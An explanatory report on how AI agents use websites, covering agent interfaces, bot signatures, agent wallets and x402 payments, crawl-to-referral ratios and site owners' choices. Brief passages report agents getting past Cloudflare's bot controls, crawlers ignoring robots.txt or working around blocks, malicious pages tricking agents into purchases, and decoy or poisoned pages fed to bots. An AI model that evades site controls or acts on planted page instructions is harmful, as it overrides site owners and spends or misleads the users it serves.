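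Cloudflare added WebMCP support to Kitesurf in September, as it announced in *The road to the agentic browser* (2026), and published the source code on 12 November. Anyone can now inspect Kitesurf, change it or run it on their own computer. Running it on Cloudflare's network requires a paid plan, and the owner has to add a login system because Kitesurf has none. Cloudflare still describes it as "experimental and under heavy development" in *Kitesurf is now open source* (2026).

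### Do agents do better with these interfaces?

Steiner and colleagues at the University of Mannheim ran the fullest independent test. They set up four simulated online shops and gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest offer for a product or buying it. The agents ran on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some used the shops' ordinary web pages, and others used the search engine, MCP or NLWeb. A search task counted as complete only if the agent returned exactly the right set of products.

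| Interface | Tasks completed | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 57% | 241,000 | $0.52 | 291 seconds |
| Search engine | 68% | 47,000 | $0.10 | 50 seconds |
| MCP | 62% | 140,000 | $0.27 | 62 seconds |
| NLWeb | 64% | 71,000 | $0.10 | 53 seconds |

The agents using web pages averaged 23 steps per task, which accounts for much of the extra time and cost. Success rates differed less, by 5 to 11 percentage points.

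Part of that difference may have come from better search. The search engine, MCP and NLWeb all used embeddings to find products, while the agents on ordinary pages had to use the shops' own search boxes. A shop could improve its search box without offering agents anything new. The agents also didn't use prompt caching, a discount that AI companies offer on text a model has recently processed. Caching would probably have helped most on ordinary pages, where agents read similar text repeatedly.

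The tasks most like booking a table were the 15 that involved filling a cart or checking out. The four models made a total of 60 attempts at these tasks with each interface. The published completion rates work out to 46 successes on ordinary pages, 48 with the search engine (which came with separate functions for buying) and 49 each with MCP and NLWeb. The difference of three successes between ordinary pages and MCP or NLWeb could easily be chance. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 completed all 15 tasks on ordinary pages but only 11 through MCP.

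MCP didn't save tokens on these tasks either. Averaged over the four models, it used about 178,000 tokens per task, compared with 163,000 on ordinary pages, partly because the tools needed product identifiers that agents had to search for first. MCP was still faster, at about 75 seconds compared with 204, and cost about a quarter less. A restaurant's booking tool that needs only a date, a time and a party size should avoid the extra searching.

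All four models date from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary pages. But they would still have to read those pages, so the savings in time and money may last longer than the advantage in success rate.

OpenAI and Google say that WebMCP is faster and more reliable than simulated clicking, but by late August neither had published a comparison. Perera tested a different proposal with the same name, in which a small file describes the buttons and fields on each page. On a demonstration shop, the file cut the text an agent had to read from 3,228 tokens to 692. Across three kinds of task, the reduction ranged from 53.5% to 78.6%, and the quality of the answers was about the same, at 97.9% with the file and 98.8% without it. Agents using the file were 13% faster at the shop but 20% slower at logging in. Perera was testing his own design, and his test pages were much smaller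 than real ones, which he says contain 10,000 to 100,000 tokens.

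## How do agents identify themselves and pay?

When a guest's agent tries to book a room, the hotel may want to know which company's software it is dealing with, which person the agent acts for, and whether that person has let it spend money. Each question needs separate evidence. An agent can prove that it runs on a well-known company's servers without revealing the guest's name, and having enough money for a room doesn't prove that the guest wanted that particular room.

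A person booking a hotel directly usually logs in and types a card number. Her agent could use her password and card, but the hotel then couldn't tell the agent from her, or from a thief with the same details. Anti-abuse systems put so much effort into spotting automation that agents are "guilty by association", according to slides about Google's reCAPTCHA bot check prepared for the IETF, an internet standards body.

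### Whose software is it?

Cloudflare notes that agents often use Chrome's user-agent string. A network address is better evidence of who runs an agent, but several companies may share one, and an operator's addresses change when it moves to different servers.

Web Bot Auth replaces these clues with a digital signature. sysdesign-wiki's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes how a crawler's operator sets it up, and an agent's operator does much the same:

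1. The operator creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign requests. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but nobody can use it to forge one.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a directory at a web address it controls. It also registers the directory with Cloudflare if it wants Cloudflare to recognise the bot.
3. When the agent requests the hotel's page, its software signs certain details of the request, including the hotel's web address and an expiry time. It sends the signature along with the request.
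4. The hotel's server, or Cloudflare on its behalf, looks up the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if someone has altered the signed details or used a different private key.

The signature covers the hotel's web address and an expiry time, so someone who copies it can't use it on another site or after it expires.

A valid signature proves only that the request came from someone who holds the private key. It doesn't identify the guest, because the company that runs the agent's browser signs for all its users. Lee made this distinction in August 2025, when Cloudflare began listing "signed agents" separately from verified bots. The first four signed agents were ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. If a thousand guests sent ChatGPT agent to the hotel's site, all their requests would carry OpenAI's signature.

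A signature doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. In October 2026, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) introduced repeated checks on whether verified bots follow robots.txt and slow down when a site replies with code 429 ("too many requests"). Previously, a bot could get verified and then start to misbehave.

A missing signature proves even less, because people's browsers don't sign their requests. A hotel that refused every unsigned visitor would lose nearly all its guests. Cloudflare also doesn't recognize some genuine agents. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* points out that operators must apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and that Cloudflare removes bots whose traffic drops off. So a small developer's agent could sign every request correctly and still not be on its list.

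### Vouching for a visitor without naming her

Signatures that name the operator work well for search engines, which have little need for privacy. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), people and the assistants acting for them need a way to show good behaviour without revealing who they are.

Privacy Pass is a standard for doing this. When a visitor passes a check, such as a picture puzzle, the company running the check issues tokens that her browser can show to other sites. The browser makes up a random number for each token and disguises it before the company signs it. The browser then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a number the company has never seen. A site can confirm that the token is genuine, but nobody can link it to the visit in which she earned it.

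PACT extends this kind of anonymous proof to sites where a visitor already has a history. If the guest has been a customer of an online bookshop for eight years, the bookshop could vouch for her when her agent first visits the hotel's site. The hotel would learn that she has a history with a site it trusts, but not her name.

The hotel would have to decide which businesses to accept references from, since an account at a shop that accepts anyone is weak evidence that a customer is reliable. Good customers can also give their agents careless instructions or let someone else use their tokens. If an agent makes ten false bookings, the hotel can't bar the customer by name.

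### One account behind a shared agent

Cloudflare addressed accountability on 5 November in a position paper, *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026). The paper covers agents, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, that a company runs on its own servers for many customers (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). A site that deals with such an agent sees the company's servers instead of the customer.

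Suppose 4,000 of a hotel's guests use the same agent service, and one of them uses it to try stolen passwords on the hotel's login page. If the hotel can recognise only the service, it has to block all 4,000 or none.

Cloudflare's solution, called a Hashed User ID, lets the hotel act on one account. When someone logs in, Cloudflare converts the login name or email address into a code that doesn't reveal it. The same login always produces the same code on the hotel's site, so the hotel can block that code without blocking the service's other customers. The same login produces a different code on every other site, so two hotels can't match their guests by comparing codes.

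A month before the November paper, Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) presented the identifier as a way to investigate abusive accounts. The November paper applied it to agents. The agent's operator doesn't need to cooperate, because Cloudflare makes the identifier from the login that passes through its network.

This also means the method doesn't work when an agent books without logging in, because there is no account to turn into a code. A blocked customer can get a new code by opening an account with another email address, and a thief who uses a customer's password gets the same code as the customer. Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection* describes the feature as optional and available in early access to companies on its Enterprise bot-management plan, which probably excludes most small hotels.

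### A name and an allowance

Cloudflare wants to give agents readable names through cloudflare.pay. A Cloudflare account holder gets a permanent web address, called a handle, and can assign names under it to agents. Cloudflare's announcement gives the example of a research agent at research.example.cloudflare.pay. The name stands in for a cryptographic key, much as a domain name stands in for a numerical network address.

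A stable name would help with free trials. If a company offers each customer one free week, one person can start dozens of agents and claim dozens of free weeks. If all those agents carry names under the same handle, the company can see that they belong to one customer. Roberts reports that owners can still remain pseudonymous. Sellers can decide whether to favour agents that give a name.

A name alone is weak evidence of identity because handles go to whoever asks first. A handle containing the hotel's name might belong to a stranger. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) reported that people were already complaining about squatters, who reserve names that others would want.

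The matching wallets would hold stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The owner would transfer money from a bank, and the service would convert it to stablecoins. The owner controls an Account Wallet and can set up a Virtual Wallet for each agent, with an allowance, a per-payment limit and a list of approved sellers.

Suppose the guest gives her agent $10, limits each payment to $0.05 and approves only the travel magazine. If the magazine charges $0.002 a page, the agent could read 5,000 pages. It could not buy a $3 report or pay another site. If it spent the money faster than she expected, she could check what it had bought before adding more.

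Roberts presented the wallet as a tool for AI shopping, but Cloudflare describes a narrower plan, in which agents use it to pay for APIs and content. The guest's agent could buy hotel reviews with it, but couldn't pay for the room unless the hotel accepted the same kind of payment.

None of this spending was possible when Cloudflare announced the wallets on 4 August. Users could only reserve handles, which can't send, receive or hold money, according to Cloudflare's documentation from 19 August. Each account can reserve one handle for free, but a reservation doesn't guarantee a wallet later, and Cloudflare offers no way to change the handle after a rebrand.

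The wallets appear not to have launched since. Cloudflare's list of posts about payments showed no wallet launch on 22 November, although *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026) had described cloudflare.pay on 30 September as though agents could already spend through it. In August, The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site, noted that Cloudflare hadn't said who would hold customers' money, what it would charge or which stablecoins the wallets would use.

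### An x402 payment, step by step

The wallets are meant to pay through x402, an open protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase created. The name comes from HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare and AWS Embed x402 Agent Payments at the Edge* (2026), the code has been in the standard since 1997, but nobody settled how to use it.

Suppose the travel magazine charges agents $0.002 to read a hotel review:

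1. The agent requests the review in the normal way.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a short message giving the price, the currency it accepts and where to send the money.
3. The agent's wallet pays, and the agent repeats the request with proof of payment attached.
4. A facilitator, a service that checks payments for sellers, confirms that the payment is valid.
5. The server sends the review.

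In simplified form, the message in the second step might contain:

```json
{"price": "0.002", "currency": "USDC", "network": "Base",
 "pay_to": "the magazine's wallet address"}
```

USDC is a dollar stablecoin from the company Circle, and Base is Coinbase's blockchain, the shared ledger that records the payment. The payment gives the agent access, so the agent never opens an account with the magazine.

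An agent paying with x402 sends at least two requests for each review, one to get the price and one to get the page. If x402 became common, it would increase the number of requests bots make.

For jobs without a fixed price, Cloudflare's documentation describes an option called "upto", in which the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller sets the actual charge when the work is done. An image service could get approval for up to $2 and then charge 40 cents for a simple picture.

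### What would 200 pages cost?

At the illustrative price of $0.002 a page, an agent that reads 200 pages spends $0.40, and a site that serves a million paid page fetches a month earns $2,000 before fees. The shopping agents that Steiner and colleagues tested on ordinary web pages cost an average of $0.52 per task to run, so paying for 200 pages would raise that to $0.92.

Lohe, Ridgely and Papper (2026), in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, give higher sample prices. These are Cloudflare's suggestions and may differ from what buyers will pay:

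| Item | Price each | Cost of 200 | Income from 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine page, invented price | $0.002 | $0.40 | $2,000 |
| API request, Cloudflare's sample price | $0.01 | $2 | $10,000 |
| Web search at "a few cents", taken as three | $0.03 | $6 | $30,000 |
| Resolved customer-support case, Cloudflare's sample price | $0.99 | $198 | $990,000 |

InfoQ reported in July that x402 had handled more than 169 million payments in its first year, between 590,000 buyers and 100,000 sellers, according to Coinbase. That is an average of about 1,690 payments per seller, which would total $3.38 for the year at $0.002 each. A few sellers probably received most of the payments, while many sold almost nothing. A site with a million paid fetches a month would handle 12 million a year, or about 7% of the protocol's first-year total. That total is a count of payments and doesn't measure how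 much money changed hands.

Fees could take a large part of such small sums. Coinbase describes the cost of a transaction as "less than a fraction of a cent", but $0.002 is only a fifth of a cent. A fee of a tenth of a cent would halve the site's income to $1,000.

Cards are far worse for single pages. Card fees would exceed a payment of less than a cent, according to Ledger Insights' *Cloudflare unveils stablecoin solution for AI agent payments*. A typical American card processor charges about 30 cents plus roughly 3%, so the fixed fee alone would be 150 times the price of the page.

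Combining payments makes cards practical again if each buyer spends enough. If one AI company bought all million pages and paid by card once a day, fees would take about 3% of the payment. But if 5,000 guests' agents each bought 200 pages, fees would take more than three-quarters of each guest's $0.40 card charge. Stablecoins therefore matter most for small buyers who visit a site once.

### Pay per crawl and the Monetization Gateway

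Cloudflare's first charging system, pay per crawl, bills large buyers at the end of each day by adding up their crawlers' purchases and charging a card or bank account. It began as a private beta for AI crawlers in July 2025. A site owner can let each crawler in for free, block it or charge it a flat price per page, which is the same across the site. A crawler's first request can include an offer to pay, which avoids an extra request for the price.

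The Monetization Gateway, the charging tool Cloudflare announced on 1 July 2026, can charge other visitors as well as crawlers. Owners write rules that set different prices for different parts of a site. The magazine could let logged-in subscribers read for free and charge everyone else. Cloudflare handles the x402 exchange on its own network, so requests from visitors who haven't paid never reach the magazine's server.

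By 30 September, the gateway was in a closed beta for eligible buyers and sellers in the United States, with payments in USDC on Base. Rohin Lohe, its product manager, told Grigera Naón that Cloudflare planned to make it widely available by early 2027. Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) lists the first sellers, which include Ceramic.ai, Stocktwits (a social network for investors) and Cloudflare's own AI Gateway. They charge for AI tokens, APIs and MCP tools. Charging agents for articles, as in the magazine example, is still mostly a plan.

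Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, released x402 charging first. In June, it made the feature available to all customers of its own content delivery network, at no cost beyond its usual security fees.

The two Cloudflare systems also differ in who handles the paperwork. In pay per crawl, Cloudflare is the merchant of record, the business formally responsible for the sale, whereas payments through the gateway go directly to the seller's wallet. A Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ asked whom he should invoice for such a payment and what rate of value added tax to apply. A European magazine might need to know each buyer's country to work out the tax, even on a payment of a fifth of a cent. In July, InfoQ found that neither Cloudflare nor AWS had answered the commenter's questions.

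Another commenter asked why a bot would pay if it could pass for a person and read the free page. A site can't charge an agent it doesn't recognise, and six of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested got past Cloudflare's free controls. Signatures are a partial remedy because they give honest agents a reason to identify themselves, such as reliable access, but they don't expose those that pose as people.

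### Cards and rival wallets

A card's fixed fee is small relative to the price of a $180 hotel room, and most hotels already take cards. Visa and Mastercard are adapting their networks so that agents can use them. In April 2025, Visa introduced tools that let an agent pay without giving the merchant the real card number. The same month, Mastercard announced a programme that lets verified agents buy things within limits their users set.

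On 14 October 2025, Cloudflare (2025) announced that it was working with the payment companies on a way for merchants to recognise these agents. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both use Web Bot Auth for this. The hotel's website, or Cloudflare in front of it, can check the agent's signature before the agent reaches the payment page.

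The card schemes try to establish more than whose software is visiting. According to PPC Land, merchants also want to know whether the agent represents an existing customer and what the customer told it to do. A hotel with that information could recognise a returning guest and check that she had asked for a room on Friday.

Several companies offer wallets that compete with Cloudflare's. MoonPay, a cryptocurrency payments company, introduced PayBox in late July for Claude and OpenAI users without technical skills. In August it added its payment tool to Grok, the chatbot on X. The brokerage Robinhood said in May that customers' agents could shop with its Gold credit card.

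| System | How the agent pays | Main use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare pay per crawl | Card or bank account, charged daily | AI crawlers reading pages | Private beta from July 2025 |
| Cloudflare Monetization Gateway | USDC through x402 | Pages, data, APIs and tools | Closed US beta since September 2026 |
| AWS charging tool | USDC through x402 | Publishers' pages | Available since June 2026 |
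| Cloudflare Wallets | Stablecoins | APIs and content | Only handle reservations as of August 2026 |
| Visa and Mastercard agent schemes | Card | Shopping | Announced in 2025 |
| MoonPay PayBox | MoonPay's wallet | Purchases by Claude and OpenAI users | Introduced in July 2026 |

The guest's agent could well use two of these on one errand, paying for reviews in USDC and for the room by card.

### Who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing?

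Suppose the guest asks for a room on 11 December, and the agent sends the date to the hotel as 12/11. The hotel's system reads the day first and sells her a non-refundable room for 12 November the following year. The guest didn't ask for that date, the hotel supplied what the agent ordered, and the agent's operator never agreed to pay for anything.

The payment method largely determines who has to recover the money in a dispute. If the agent used her card, she can ask the bank for a chargeback, which reverses the payment. The hotel then has to prove that the sale was valid or lose the money, and it may also owe a fee. If the agent paid in stablecoins, the hotel already has the money, and she has to persuade it to give a refund. Lohe and colleagues list "zero chargebacks" among the attractions of stablecoins, which is right for sellers, but buyers lose a protection that cards normally provide.

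Under x402, an agent pays before it can see what it has bought, so a dishonest site could sell thousands of empty pages for a fraction of a cent each. Hardly anyone would seek a refund for a $0.002 page. The buyer's main protection is to stop paying that site.

In *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*, Cloudflare proposed a deferred payment scheme that would leave time for disputes. The buyer commits now to paying later, possibly in one payment for many purchases. The seller therefore has to trust the buyer to pay, which x402's immediate payments were meant to make unnecessary.

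Spending limits reduce the damage from fraud. A Virtual Wallet uses an API key, a secret code that works like a password, so anyone who steals the key can spend what's in the wallet. With a $10 allowance, a thief can take at most $10. A list of approved sellers also helps if a malicious page tricks the agent into trying to buy from an unfamiliar site.

Limits are less useful for preventing mistakes. InfoQ's August article points out that Cloudflare's controls apply to single payments, not to sequences of them. An agent that mistakenly books two rooms for the same night may stay within its allowance and pay only approved hotels, so each payment passes every check. Only software with information about what the guest wanted could detect the mistake.

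The November paper argues that nearly all of the 14 problems it lists, including disputed purchases, fall on websites. That is plausible for card payments, where the hotel can lose the room and the money, but a guest who can't recover $180 in stablecoins bears the loss herself. Cloudflare sells its services to websites and looks at the problem from their side.

According to Rijo, Cloudflare wants a website and its customer to have the same business relationship and security duties whether or not the customer uses an agent. The site should be able to hold the customer accountable, and the agent's operator should be accountable too. This principle doesn't settle how to divide the $180 between a guest who gave a clear instruction and an operator whose software garbled it. Cloudflare has announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take agent identity to standards bodies, but it hasn't named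 the members. Roberts wrote in August that regulators would also need to develop rules for this kind of commerce.

The paper says sites can't solve the problem by blocking agents, because that stops working once most traffic comes from them. It gives no figure for how much traffic agents generate now. While agents remain a small part of traffic, a hotel that finds them too risky can still block those it recognises without losing many bookings.

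A simpler safeguard is for the agent to stop at the payment page, as it does with Shopify's WebMCP tools, and let the guest complete the purchase. A guest who sees "12 November" above the payment button can catch the mistake, and the hotel has better evidence that she agreed. Approving 200 payments of $0.002 this way would be impractical, so small purchases will probably rely on spending limits set in advance.

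## What does the change mean for people who run websites?

The effect depends mostly on how a site makes money. An agent that books a room is as good for a hotel as any other customer, but an agent that reads a travel magazine's reviews sees none of the ads that fund the magazine.

### Paying to serve the same page again

Cloudflare counts billions of requests from well-behaved bots for pages that haven't changed, but it did not say over what period. Prince has said that Cloudflare's network handles half a billion requests a second, or a billion every two seconds, so the waste could be serious or negligible.

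If the hotel changes its cancellation terms once a year and a crawler fetches them every day, about 364 of the year's 365 fetches are wasted. Web servers have long had a partial remedy. A crawler can send the date of its stored copy, and if the page hasn't changed since, the server can reply "not modified" instead of sending it again. The server still has to handle every request, but its reply is tiny.

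Plain pages are cheap to send. At an assumed price of ten cents a gigabyte, a million fetches of a 100-kilobyte page would use 100 gigabytes and cost $10. If the bots also downloaded a two-megabyte photograph each time, the bill would rise by $200.

Pages that the server has to generate for each request are a bigger problem. Suppose the hotel's booking calendar has a separate address for every combination of 365 dates, four room types and six party sizes. A bot that follows every link will trigger 8,760 searches of the hotel's database, while a guest might trigger three. Storing copies on Cloudflare won't help much, since hardly anyone else will request the same combination before the answer changes. Cloudflare and the Swiss university ETH Zurich have studied how bots defeat storage systems designed around human browsing, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from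 sites that disallow training* (2026).

Bots also arrive in bursts. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cloudflare blocks AI bots from scraping web content without permission* says that AI crawlers have sometimes stretched sites' bandwidth to the limit, though it gives no figures. Agents could have a similar effect. Cloudflare's November paper, as Rijo quotes it, says that agents "run around the clock" and work in parallel, while owners plan their sites' capacity around people, who get tired and give up.

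According to TechnologyChecker, shops received 25.7% of verified crawlers' requests in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other type of site and up from 23.1% in the first quarter. News and media sites received 8.6%. TechnologyChecker says crawlers return to shops because prices and stock change daily. Some of these repeat visits are therefore useful, including to the shops, because they can help chatbots quote current prices.

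### Crawling in exchange for visitors

Website owners put up with crawlers for decades because search engines sent them readers. For example, a search engine would copy a magazine's review but show only the title and a line or two. Anyone who wanted more had to click through to the magazine's site, where they saw an advertisement. A chatbot can give the review's substance in its answer, so fewer people need to click.

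Cloudflare measures this exchange with the crawl-to-refer ratio, the number of pages a company's bots fetch from sites for each visitor the company sends to them. Belson and Rhea explain in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* that Cloudflare divides the number of HTML pages it serves to all of a company's bots by the number of HTML requests that arrive through links on the company's own sites. It identifies those requests by the Referer header, a line the browser sends to show which site the visitor came from. If a company's bots fetch 2,000 of the hotel's pages and four people click through from the company's chatbot, the ratio is 500.

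TechnologyChecker collected the ratios for 2026 from Cloudflare Radar. The last column below turns them round, to show how many visitors a site could expect from a million fetches:

| Company | 28 days to 22 June | Third quarter | September | Visitors per million pages fetched, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 186 | 1,083 | 2,283 | about 920 |
| Anthropic | 4,580 | 988 | 555 | about 1,010 |
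| OpenAI | 848 | 309 | – | about 3,240 |
| Google | 5 | 4.88 | – | about 205,000 |

If the magazine earns two cents in advertising from each visitor, a million fetches by Google's bots bring in about $4,100, while a million by Anthropic's bring in about $20.

The magazine would do far better by charging Anthropic. At $0.002 a page, the price used earlier for x402 payments, a million fetches would earn $2,000. But a company that had to pay would first stop refetching unchanged pages, so there would be fewer than a million paid fetches. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare switched in July from charging per crawl to a scheme that pays publishers when their work contributes to an AI answer.

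### Why the ratio jumps about

Anthropic's ratio fell from 70,900 in one week of June 2025, shortly before Cloudflare introduced the measure, to 555 by September 2026. Perplexity's rose about 15-fold between the second quarter of 2026 and September. These swings are too large to reflect only changes in the companies' relationships with publishers.

The ratio of pages crawled to visitors sent can change because of either number. Belson and Rhea connected a 19.4% fall in Google's ratio in one week to a drop in Googlebot's crawling, which left publishers no better off. They also saw OpenAI's training crawler nearly stop for several periods in a single month. When a company sends few visitors, a small change in their number can change the ratio a lot. If a company fetches a million pages and sends 1,000 people, its ratio is 1,000. If it then sends 500 fewer people, the ratio doubles without any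 extra crawling. Mistral, a French AI company, had a ratio of 310,122 for the third quarter, and in September Cloudflare reported it as infinite, presumably because Cloudflare recorded no visitors from Mistral.

Anthropic's share of verified-bot requests fell from 12.7% in June to 7.3% in September, a drop of a little over 40%, while its ratio of crawls to referrals fell by nearly 90%. If verified bots' total traffic stayed about level, the number of visitors Cloudflare attributed to Anthropic must have grown roughly four- or fivefold. More people may have clicked, or more of the same clicks may have carried a Referer header.

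That second possibility is a weakness in the measure. Belson and Rhea found that links opened from Claude's app carried no such header, and they believed the same was true of other companies' apps. Cloudflare would miss those visitors, so the ratios are probably too high, by an unknown amount.

The ratio also counts training crawlers and user-action fetches together. Suppose the guest's assistant uses a declared bot to read eight of the hotel's pages and then books a room through the hotel's API, earning the hotel $180. The eight fetches make the assistant's company look more one-sided, and the booking doesn't count as a visit.

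The ratio also doesn't measure what a visitor is worth. Someone who has compared hotels in a conversation with a chatbot may arrive nearly ready to book. If a search engine sends a hotel 1,000 people and 2% book, the hotel gets 20 bookings. If a chatbot sends 300 and 7% book, it gets 21. These rates are invented, but they show how a shop or hotel could lose most of its visitors without losing any sales. The magazine would still lose revenue, because its advertisers pay for views.

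The ratio is probably most useful for a single site. Cloudflare's changelog describes a dashboard that shows a site's ratio for each company over a day, a week or a month, but only to customers on the Enterprise bot-management plan. PPC Land reports that ratios in data from that dashboard range from 118 to nearly 50,000 crawls per visitor.

### Blocking can cost visitors too

Blocking a crawler because of a bad ratio may reduce a site's traffic. News publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School reported by PPC Land. PPC Land also quotes a figure of 23.1% of monthly visits from the same research, but doesn't explain why the two figures differ so much.

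If the finding is right, AI companies were helping these publishers as well as taking from them. Their services would have been sending the publishers readers, or helping them get noticed in some other way, until blocking ended that. But if the traffic figures included any bots, part of the loss was just blocked crawlers no longer visiting. Publishers that chose to block may also have already been in more trouble than those that didn't, although a careful comparison group would account for that.

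Neither percentage is enough to judge whether blocking was a mistake, because that also depends on what a publisher can earn by selling its content to AI companies. A magazine that loses 7% of its visits is better off if an AI company pays more for its archive than those visits were worth, but without a buyer it only loses the visits.

### How bots distort a site's statistics

Suppose 5,000 people visit an online shop in a week and 100 of them buy something. The conversion rate, the share of visits that end in a sale, is 2%. Now add 5,000 visits from bots that the shop's software takes for people. Each visit in this example loads two advertisements, and people click on 50 of them in all:

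| | People only | With 5,000 undetected bot visits |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Sales | 100 | 100 |
| Conversion rate | 2% | 1% |
| Advertisements loaded | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Clicks on advertisements | 50 | 50 |
| Click rate | 0.5% | 0.25% |

The shop has sold as much as before, but its owner may conclude that the new checkout page is driving people away and pay someone to redesign it. The advertisers may conclude that the shop's visitors aren't interested in their products. If they pay by the view, they have also paid for 10,000 views by bots. When better bot detection removes the bots from the visitor count, the conversion rate doubles, and the owner may credit the redesign.

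Only some bots cause this trouble. Many analytics services count a visit only when a script runs in the visitor's browser, so they don't count a crawler that just downloads the HTML. The shop's server records include it. An agent that drives a full browser runs the script and may show up as a person in both the analytics and the server records.

Radar's own data shows the distortion. In the third quarter of 2026, desktop computers appeared to make 60.4% of all requests, according to TechnologyChecker, but only 45.6% of those that Cloudflare classed as human. Bots account for the difference, because 87.3% of their requests seem to come from desktops. A hotel that looked only at the combined figure would prioritize the desktop version of its site when most of its guests were using phones.

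Bots also distort trends. The desktop share of human and bot traffic combined rose by 6.15 percentage points in a year, but only 2.17 of those points came from people changing devices. The rest came from bots making up more of the traffic and looking more like desktops.

Filtering out every bot creates a different error once agents start to buy things. If agents made 20 of the shop's 100 sales and the software removes their visits but keeps their orders, it still reports a 2% conversion rate, even though people made only 80 purchases in 5,000 visits, or 1.6%. To avoid this, a shop would need to count agents separately, and few can. Cloudflare now shows some customers when a recognised AI assistant logs in or signs up, and for which account, but according to its changelog, assistants it doesn't recognise look like ordinary traffic.

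### What an owner can do

A website owner's simplest choices are to let a bot in or block it. The owner can also use robots.txt to ask it to stay away, but some crawlers ignore the file. According to PPC Land, TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI companies, found that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that sites had disallowed. Companies also differ on what the file covers. In February 2026, Anthropic committed to having all three of its bots obey it. OpenAI had removed a similar commitment for ChatGPT-User two months earlier, arguing that a fetch requested by a user isn't automated crawling.

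It helps if the file matches the site's actual blocks. In August, Lee wrote in *Say it once* (2026) that some crawlers treat a mismatch as an excuse to ignore the file or try to get around the blocks. Cloudflare's Bot Preference Sync addresses this by rewriting the file to match the owner's chosen settings.

Limiting bots is milder than blocking them. The hotel could allow a bot one page every few seconds and reject faster requests with code 429, or put agents in a queue when the site is busy. An owner can also restrict what a bot does with a page afterwards. In July, Lee and Becker proposed three levels in *Your site, your rules*: use the page once and store nothing, index it with an excerpt and a link, or summarise and reproduce it. Like the rest of robots.txt, these are requests, though Cloudflare says it will remove verified status from bots that abuse them.

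Owners can also charge bots for access or build an agent interface. What makes sense depends on what the site is for:

| Site | Search crawlers | Training crawlers | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| News site with advertising | Allow | Block, or license for a fee | Charge, or block on pages with advertisements |
| Shop | Allow | Allow | Allow, with tools for searching and buying |
| Software documentation | Allow | Allow | Allow, with plain-text pages |
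| Charity that publishes data | Allow | Allow up to a limit | Allow up to a limit, then charge |

Lee reasons that a shop may want AI companies to train on everything it has, so that its sofas come up when someone asks a chatbot for one. A software company is in much the same position, because a programmer's agent is more likely to use its product if the agent can read the documentation, and the product is what the programmer pays for. That changes if the documentation site makes its money from advertisements or from selling courses to people who read it.

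In August, Cloudflare suggested the charity's policy, which is to let people and bots use the data up to a limit, then offer heavy users more for a fee that covers the extra cost. A charity that depends on donations has another problem, because an agent can pass on its advice on, say, flood repairs without the appeal for donations at the bottom of the page.

More than one row of the table may apply to a site. The hotel could treat its booking pages like a shop's and charge for the walking guides its owner has spent ten years writing.

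### Feeding bots false pages

Some owners would rather waste a bot's time than refuse it because, as Lee and Elmore explain in their August post, if a site always gives the same refusal, the bot's developer can keep changing things until one attempt gets through. They call this the "Bot Antibiotic Problem". One answer is to respond at random, so that the developer can't tell which change worked.

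Another is AI Labyrinth, which sends unauthorised bots into pages written by an AI model. Lee and Elmore described three versions, due towards the end of 2026. The maze version produces endless linked pages for the bot to follow. The summary version gives the bot a plausible condensed page that is meant to be useless as training data. The poison version supplies false information, such as fake prices or stock levels.

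A crawler lost in the maze keeps requesting HTML pages. If Radar counts those requests, the maze raises the share of traffic that Radar attributes to bots.

Poison is the riskiest choice because visitors can be mislabelled. Suppose the hotel shows suspected bots a price of $90 for its $180 room, and Cloudflare mistakes a guest's agent for a scraper. The agent tells her the room is $90, and she discovers the real price when she goes to pay. Blocking the agent would have annoyed her less. If a chatbot's search index picks up the fake price, the chatbot may repeat it to hundreds of people who have never visited the site. A magazine trying to spoil a stolen copy of its archive risks less, but it still has to avoid ever showing the false version to a reader.

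### Sites are refusing more crawlers

The share of crawler requests that got a 4xx error rose from 14.4% in the third quarter of 2025 to 37.3% a year later. TechnologyChecker calls these requests "blocked", but 4xx errors include not only refusals but also missing pages, instructions to slow down, and requests for payment (code 402). It therefore counts a site that offers to sell a page to a crawler as blocking that crawler.

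Missing pages are unlikely to explain most of the rise, since there is no obvious reason for crawlers to have become so much worse at finding pages in a year. The timing fits an increase in blocking, as Cloudflare introduced its pay-per-crawl scheme in July 2025 and was urging owners to block AI bots. Most of the rise had happened by the second quarter of 2026, when the rate was already 35.8%.

The 37% figure is a share of requests, not of sites. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 17% of sites on Cloudflare block AI training and fewer than 1% block search. A minority of sites can produce a large share of the refusals if crawlers visit them most or keep trying after being refused.

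TechnologyChecker found a bot-defence product on about 19% of the 29.9 million live business sites it examined in September. The most common was Google's reCAPTCHA, which often protects only a contact form. Retail companies were slightly less likely than average to have any defence, although bots crawl retail sites more than any other kind. Retailers may have neglected the issue, or they may want bots to visit.

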